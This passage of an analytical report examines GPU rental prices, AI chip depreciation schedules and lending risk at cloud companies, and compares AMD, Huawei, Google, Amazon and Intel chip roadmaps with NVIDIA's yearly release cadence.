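| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot | B200 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract | B300 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract | B300 |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | spot | Rubin |

Spot prices are for immediate use and contract prices are for a longer commitment, so the rows are not one continuous series. The first large fall came before any better NVIDIA GPU was shipping in volume. The most likely cause is the growing supply of H100s, though some customers may already have been waiting for Blackwell. Blackwell probably contributed to the later decline. Contract rents then rose 38 percent in five months while B300s were reaching customers. Competition from a better GPU can't explain a rise in rents, so demand must have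 grown faster than supply. Zeoli adds that on-demand capacity sold out and CoreWeave reported rising prices for A100s, H100s and H200s in the same quarter.

Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent annual growth in performance per dollar means that the cost of a given amount of new computing falls by about a third each year. Had H100 spot rents fallen at that rate from $3.60 in early 2025, they would have been about $1.90 in September 2026. The actual price was about 45 percent higher. The shortage could account for most of that difference, but this is a loose estimate because the starting price may already have included a scarcity premium and Epoch's trend ends in 2025.

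The A100 has a longer rental price history. AWS charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and Zeoli puts the going rate in 2026 at $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18 percent a year. Power and space cost about $0.40 an hour. If rents keep falling at the same pace, they will take another five to seven years to reach that cost.

Older chips still have customers partly because owners can move them to less demanding work. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* describes an A100 used to train models from 2021, to respond quickly to users from 2024, and to run bulk inference, where speed matters less, from 2026. The article puts the resulting economic life at six to seven years.

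In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this to limited power and older buildings. A hall built for air-cooled servers often can't take a liquid-cooled Rubin rack, so the A100s in it aren't taking space that Rubin could use. But where an owner could install new racks, scarce power is a reason to remove old chips early, because Rubin does far more FP8 work per watt.

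### What the companies assume

The large cloud companies adopted long depreciation periods for their servers before most AI spending began. AWS was the first to lengthen them, and Microsoft and Google had reached six years by 2023, according to SiliconANGLE. The companies were thinking mainly of ordinary servers, but they applied the same periods to AI chips. Sean (2026) reports in *GPU Depreciation Explained* that Amazon went from five years to six in January 2024, and compiled the following figures from the companies' latest annual reports.

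| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change reported | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, 5 for some | Some equipment cut from 6 to 5 in January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most extended to 5.5 in January 2025 | $2.92 billion less depreciation |
| Alphabet | generally 6 years | none | none |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | none | none |
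| CoreWeave | 6 years | Extended from 5 to 6 in January 2023 | $20 million less expense |

Amazon said it made the cut because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its schedule on the same day, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 net income. The changes left the two companies half a year apart, with Amazon at five years for the affected equipment and Meta at five and a half for most of its own, both well above three years. None of the five companies reports GPUs separately from other servers and network equipment, so outsiders can't see what useful life any of them assumes for AI chips alone.

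Zeoli's figures can be used to calculate the rent each depreciation schedule requires. He puts an H100 at $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and assumes that customers rent it 70 percent of the time. To cover straight-line depreciation and $0.40 an hour in running costs, the owner needs to charge $1.49 an hour on a six-year schedule, $1.70 on a five-year one and $2.57 on a three-year one. The October 2025 low was just enough for the five-year schedule. These rents leave out interest and staff costs, so an owner would need somewhat more in practice.

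Zeoli accepts a six-year life for the chips but objects to charging the same depreciation every year. He estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 nets $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and about $12,000 a year by its fourth. Straight-line depreciation equals 21 percent of that cash in the first year and 56 percent in the sixth. If a company bought the same number of chips every year, the low percentages on its new chips would offset the high ones on its old chips. But these companies are expanding fast, so most of their chips are in their profitable early years. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31 percent of the cash from a fleet growing by half each year, compared with 40 percent for a fleet that isn't growing. Profit margins would therefore shrink when growth stops, even if every chip lasted the full six years.

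### Whether the investment pays

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that the debate mixes three separate questions: whether companies spread the cost of chips over too many years, how much they must spend just to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. To see how much an outsider could learn, he reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it has, and because it doesn't rent computing to others. He concludes that old chips still working doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough, and he wants companies to publish enough for investors to check each point.

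This explains why Burry and his critics can both cite good evidence. An A100 contract running to 2029 is evidence of a long useful life, but it doesn't show how much Meta must spend to stay competitive, which could be far more than its depreciation. Based on Epoch AI's trends, a company would have to multiply its spending by about 1.7 each year to keep a constant share of the world's AI computing, whether or not its old chips still worked.

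A profitable old chip also doesn't show that new purchases will be profitable. Zeoli's 2023 buyer recovered the $40,000 in about a year and a half because early rents were high. A buyer who paid the same price but earned $2.35 an hour from the start would net about $12,000 a year and need more than three years to break even. They would lose about $4,000 if the chip's economic life were three years and gain about $32,000 if it were six. Useful life therefore matters much more to recent buyers than to those who bought during the first shortage.

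According to Rajgopal, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said at the DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. A year earlier, he had said Microsoft was spacing out its purchases so that its chips would not all become obsolete at once, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Better software can raise an H100's output, but it also runs on Rubin, so it protects the H100's rental price only if the H100 gains more from it than Rubin does or computing stays scarce.

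### Why lenders care

Hyperscalers can use old chips for their own products, and if they overestimate how long chips keep their value, they can cover the loss from other profits. CoreWeave has less room for error because its main business is renting out GPUs. It depreciates them over six years, so after three years half of a GPU's cost is still on its books. If the chip were worth nothing by then, CoreWeave would have to write off that half.

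CoreWeave's lenders accepted the same six-year straight-line depreciation and assumed no resale value at the end, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The loan terms also bar CoreWeave from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. The debt is secured mainly by the revenue that customers have already agreed to pay. Zeoli notes that loans against GPUs typically fall due over three to five years, within the customer's contract, so a lender can be repaid before anyone learns what the chips earn afterwards. Shareholders bear most of the risk of those later years.

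Lenders still depend on the customer paying. Microsoft provided about 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and CoreWeave also lists Microsoft as a competitor. The largest customer's share fell to 40 percent in the first half of 2026, but only because total revenue doubled. If a large customer defaulted, the lenders would need the chips to earn enough from other customers.

In June 2025 the AI company xAI arranged $5 billion of debt. McNulty writes that if xAI defaults, its lenders can take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs and rent it out until they recover their money. Their recovery would then depend directly on the market rent for older chips and on keeping people who know how to run the cluster.

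### How much depends on yearly releases

Most of this dispute would exist even if NVIDIA still released a chip every two years. Companies would still have to guess at useful lives, rents would be highest early on, and lenders would worry about what happens when a contract ends. An older chip loses value because newer chips provide more computing per dollar and per watt each year. If the yearly rate of improvement is the same, a six-year-old chip ends up equally far behind whether the gains came in three large steps or six small ones.

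The refreshes have also done little so far to lower the value of older chips, because they helped with only some kinds of work. Rubin threatens that value much more, but it arrived about two years after Blackwell, a gap the old schedule would also have allowed.

Yearly releases affect when companies should buy. B200 owners had only about nine months to charge a premium for having the best chip. A company that buys in one large batch is more exposed to that risk than one that spreads out its orders, as Nadella says Microsoft now does. Burry's estimate of a three-year useful life would be much more plausible if NVIDIA delivered a gain as large as Rubin's every year and made enough chips to end the shortage.

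## How competitors' roadmaps compare with NVIDIA's

After NVIDIA promised yearly releases, AMD and Huawei did too, and Google and Amazon now release chips about as often. AMD comes closest to matching NVIDIA, with a rack that reached customers in the same quarter as Rubin. Huawei has met its main chip dates so far, but its chips are many times slower than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's schedule probably pushed AMD to speed up, while the other companies had their own reasons.

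"Keeping pace" can mean promising a product every year, shipping one every year, or matching the speed of NVIDIA's hardware. Comparing single chips can give a very different result from comparing whole racks. Amazon's Trainium3 chip, for example, runs at about 2.5 petaflop/s in FP8, half the speed of a B200. But Amazon links up to 144 of them into one machine, whose total speed is almost exactly that of a Blackwell rack with 72 packages.

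### Promised and actual dates

| Company | Product | Promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | MI325X | Q4 2024 | launched Oct 2024 |
| AMD | MI350 series | 2025 | launched Jun 2025 |
| AMD | MI400 series, Helios rack | 2026 | volume shipments and first racks running Jul–Sep 2026 |
| AMD | MI500 series | 2027 | still to come |
| Huawei | Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | launched on a card in Mar 2026 |
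| Huawei | Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | serving users by Dec 1, 2026 |
| Huawei | Atlas 950 system, 8,192 chips | Q4 2026 | 1,024-chip version shown Jul 2026 |
| Huawei | Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | now planned for Q1 and Q3 2027 |
| Huawei | Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | still planned for 2028 |
| Google | TPU v5p | no public date | available Apr 2024 |
| Google | Trillium (sixth generation) | late 2024 | available Dec 2024 |
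| Google | Ironwood (seventh generation) | late 2025 | available Nov 2025 |
| Amazon | Trainium1 | 2021 | available Oct 2022 |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | 2024 | available Dec 2024 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | late 2025 | available Dec 2025 |
| Intel | Rialto Bridge | samples in 2023 | canceled Mar 2023 |
| Intel | Falcon Shores | 2024, then 2025 | canceled as a product Jan 2025 |
| Intel | Gaudi 3 | 2024 | launched Sep 2024 |

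### AMD

AMD is NVIDIA's main American rival in data-center GPUs. At Computex in June 2024, its chief executive, Lisa Su, presented a roadmap with an "annual cadence" (AMD, 2024). The MI325X was due in the fourth quarter of that year, the MI350 series in 2025 and the MI400 series in 2026.

AMD has met all three dates. The MI325X was a refresh that used the same GPU dies as the December 2023 MI300X but had more memory. AMD advertised it in June 2024 with up to 288 gigabytes, according to Constellation Research's *AMD outlines new GPUs, Instinct accelerators with annual cadence*, but the version launched in October had 256. The MI350 series in 2025 and the MI400 series in 2026 each brought a new architecture, as a strict reading of a yearly schedule requires. NVIDIA has not released new architectures in two consecutive years since its 2023 announcement.

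The MI400 series was also AMD's entry into rack-scale systems. Its Helios rack has 72 MI455X GPUs and 31 terabytes of memory and costs $5 million to $5.5 million, according to *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026). Helios has 50% more memory than a Vera Rubin rack. When AMD previewed the MI400 series in 2025, it gave speeds of 20 petaflop/s per GPU in FP8 and 40 in FP4. Rubin's specified speeds are close to these. It is slightly slower in FP8, and in FP4 it is slower for training but faster for inference.

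AMD claims to have the fastest GPU and the best rack-scale AI hardware in the world, Killian (2026) reported in *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More*. One reason for doubt is that the first Helios systems send traffic between GPUs over Ethernet, the standard technology for computer networks. Shilov (2026) warned in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that this could hold back performance. Su said in November that customers were seeing very strong performance, but she was describing early deployments of her own company's product.

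In July 2026, AMD said that Helios was in full production and would ship by the end of September (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). AMD met that schedule. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD shipped the MI455X in volume that quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle got their first racks running. NVIDIA's first 72-GPU rack had reached customers about a year and a half before Helios, so AMD skipped that generation of racks and shipped Helios alongside NVIDIA's next one.

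AMD is still far behind in volume. Its data-center revenue for the quarter, including CPUs, was $8.5 billion, less than half of NVIDIA's revenue from Vera Rubin alone in that product's first quarter on sale. Su expects Helios deployments to rise substantially by the end of 2026, and AMD and its customers are planning for roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027. Peddie (2026) reports in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* that AMD added the MI450X in November, a version with less memory that keeps the rack's throughput. Given the price of memory, AMD probably added it to make more GPUs from the same memory supply.

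### Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei published its roadmap in September 2025. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, promised "a 1-year release cycle" and that computing power would double with each release. The Ascend 950 would reach 1 petaflop/s in FP8, the Ascend 960 would reach 2 and the Ascend 970 would reach 4.

Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the FP8 speed of NVIDIA's H100 from 2022 and about a seventeenth of Rubin's. Even the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, would be slower than the B200 that NVIDIA shipped in 2024. Huawei plans to double speed every year, which is only slightly faster than the growth of about 1.8 times a year that NVIDIA achieved between the H100 and Rubin. If both rates continued, the gap would close by about a tenth each year.

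Xu's answer was to link far more chips. He said the Atlas 950, a system of 8,192 Ascend chips, would have 6.7 times the computing power of NVIDIA's Rubin rack. But the Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets and covers 1,000 square meters, while NVIDIA's rack is a single cabinet. Per cabinet, Rubin is about 25 times as fast in FP8. Seven Rubin racks would exceed the Atlas 950's total, although NVIDIA doesn't link separate racks as tightly as Huawei plans to link its cabinets.

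Huawei has kept to its chip schedule better than to its plans for these large systems. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Huawei showed a working Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full size. The planned size of the next system has also fallen. Xu planned up to 15,488 Ascend 960 chips in one system, while *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) gives a maximum of 4,096. Smaller systems are easier to build and sell, and Huawei can still join several in a cluster.

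It is unclear how many Ascend 950 systems customers have. 董 reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 by September 2026, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives that figure for the older Ascend 910C. TechNode's version is more plausible, since Xu had already counted more than 300 Ascend 910C systems a year earlier and the Ascend 950DT was not due until the last quarter of 2026.

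The best evidence that the newer chip works comes from a customer, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which on December 1, 2026 published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, users waited a median of 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens per second. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (连, 2026) identifies the machines as Ascend 950DTs and gives revenue of 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour.

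These results are for one model in DeepSeek's own deployment, where the system had already processed and stored most of the input. They show that Huawei's chip can run a commercial service, but not how well it trains models or how many chips Huawei can make.

Huawei has since moved up the launch of the first Ascend 960 by nine months and the second by three. Shilov (2026) also reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that one of them will be twice as fast in FP4 as previously expected. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, and launching earlier adds little computing power if the factories are already full.

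### Google, Amazon and Intel

Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, called TPUs (tensor processing units) and Trainium respectively, and also rent them to other companies. The last three TPU generations dated in the table arrived 8 and 11 months apart, and in April 2026 Google announced an eighth generation for later that year. Trainium2 came 26 months after Trainium1, and Trainium3 followed 12 months later. Both companies have therefore recently matched or beaten a yearly schedule. Google's Ironwood TPU delivers about 4.6 petaflop/s in FP8, nearly as much as NVIDIA's B200, but it came a year later.

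Intel, by contrast, canceled Rialto Bridge, a data-center GPU, in March 2023 and told customers it would move to a new GPU every two years. It delayed the next one, Falcon Shores, from 2024 to 2025 and then decided to use it only for internal testing. Intel launched Gaudi 3, from a separate line of AI chips, in 2024, but sales fell short of its $500 million target for the year. Intel had the same reasons to hurry as AMD and a longer history in data centers, so competitive pressure alone was not enough to produce yearly releases.

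### Whether NVIDIA forced the others to speed up

AMD announced its yearly schedule eight months after NVIDIA's slide appeared in October 2023, and a day after Huang presented his own roadmap at Computex, as Constellation Research notes. The timing suggests that AMD may have been responding to NVIDIA. A company can't plan three generations of chips in a day, but eight months is long enough to add a refresh with more memory, such as the MI325X.

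A new architecture commonly takes about three years from first design to shipment, so AMD must have begun work on the MI350 series before NVIDIA's slide appeared. AMD had also released new architectures a year apart before, the MI100 in 2020 and the MI200 series in 2021. Google announced its first three TPUs in 2016, 2017 and 2018, then slowed down. It released the TPU v5e in August 2023, before NVIDIA's slide appeared.

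The companies don't mention NVIDIA's schedule when they explain their roadmaps. Su told reporters at Computex that the market required newer products and capabilities. Xu said that Huawei's goal was to keep up with growing demand, and that research on the links for its large systems had begun in 2019. These statements are weak evidence of their motives, because a company has little reason to admit that it is following a rival. But Xu was watching NVIDIA closely, since he compared his systems with the racks NVIDIA planned for 2026 and 2027.

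The claim's weakest assumption is that nothing else could have caused the change. Demand for AI computing rose sharply after 2022, and every supplier could sell more chips by improving them sooner. Memory makers' schedules also affected when both AMD and NVIDIA could release new chips. A newer type of memory made NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X possible in 2024, and the next type went into NVIDIA's Rubin and AMD's MI455X in 2026. Both companies also depend on TSMC's new manufacturing processes.

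Shared suppliers can't explain Huawei's schedule, since Huawei makes its own memory for the Ascend 950 and has lost access to TSMC. But Huawei has another motive, because the United States has restricted NVIDIA's sales to China since 2022 and Chinese companies need a domestic supplier. Amazon sped up its chip releases after NVIDIA's announcement, but it had also just invested in Anthropic, which agreed to use Trainium chips and gave Amazon a large customer for better ones.

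NVIDIA may itself have been responding to AMD. In June 2023 AMD showed the MI300X with 192 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as the H100. That November, a month before the MI300X went on sale, NVIDIA announced the H200, which narrowed the gap. This fits SemiAnalysis's view that the yearly schedule was meant to stop rivals from catching up. Most likely, AMD and NVIDIA pushed each other to move faster, though demand and new memory would have sped up both companies anyway.

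### Who benefits from a yearly schedule

A yearly schedule may keep rivals behind, but it also gives NVIDIA less time to absorb delays. A six-month delay takes up half of a one-year interval but only a quarter of a two-year one. If the Kyber rack slips to 2028, NVIDIA will still be selling 72-GPU racks in 2027, when AMD plans to release the MI500 series. AMD's Helios rack also has 72 GPUs.

For now, NVIDIA would probably lose few customers over a delay, because buyers have trouble finding enough chips from anyone. Kovar reports that Su, asked whether more components would mean more sales, said demand was strong and AMD was working with suppliers to get more wafers, packaging and memory. NVIDIA's supply commitments may therefore protect it better than its release dates. Those dates would matter more if supply caught up and customers could choose freely.

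Google and Amazon have less need to match NVIDIA every year because they avoid paying its profit margin. At a gross margin of 75 percent, NVIDIA charges four times what its products cost to make. At Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent annual growth in performance per dollar, a fourfold improvement takes about three and a half years. A company that paid only the production cost could in theory use chips that far behind NVIDIA's and still get as much computing for its money. Design costs, suppliers' margins and higher power use all reduce the price advantage, but even a twofold advantage would make up for a lag of about 21 months.

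The allowance is smaller when power is limited or when a company rents its chips to outsiders. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's and Amazon's chips and was among the first customers for Helios, so it can move some of its work to whichever supplier offers the best terms.
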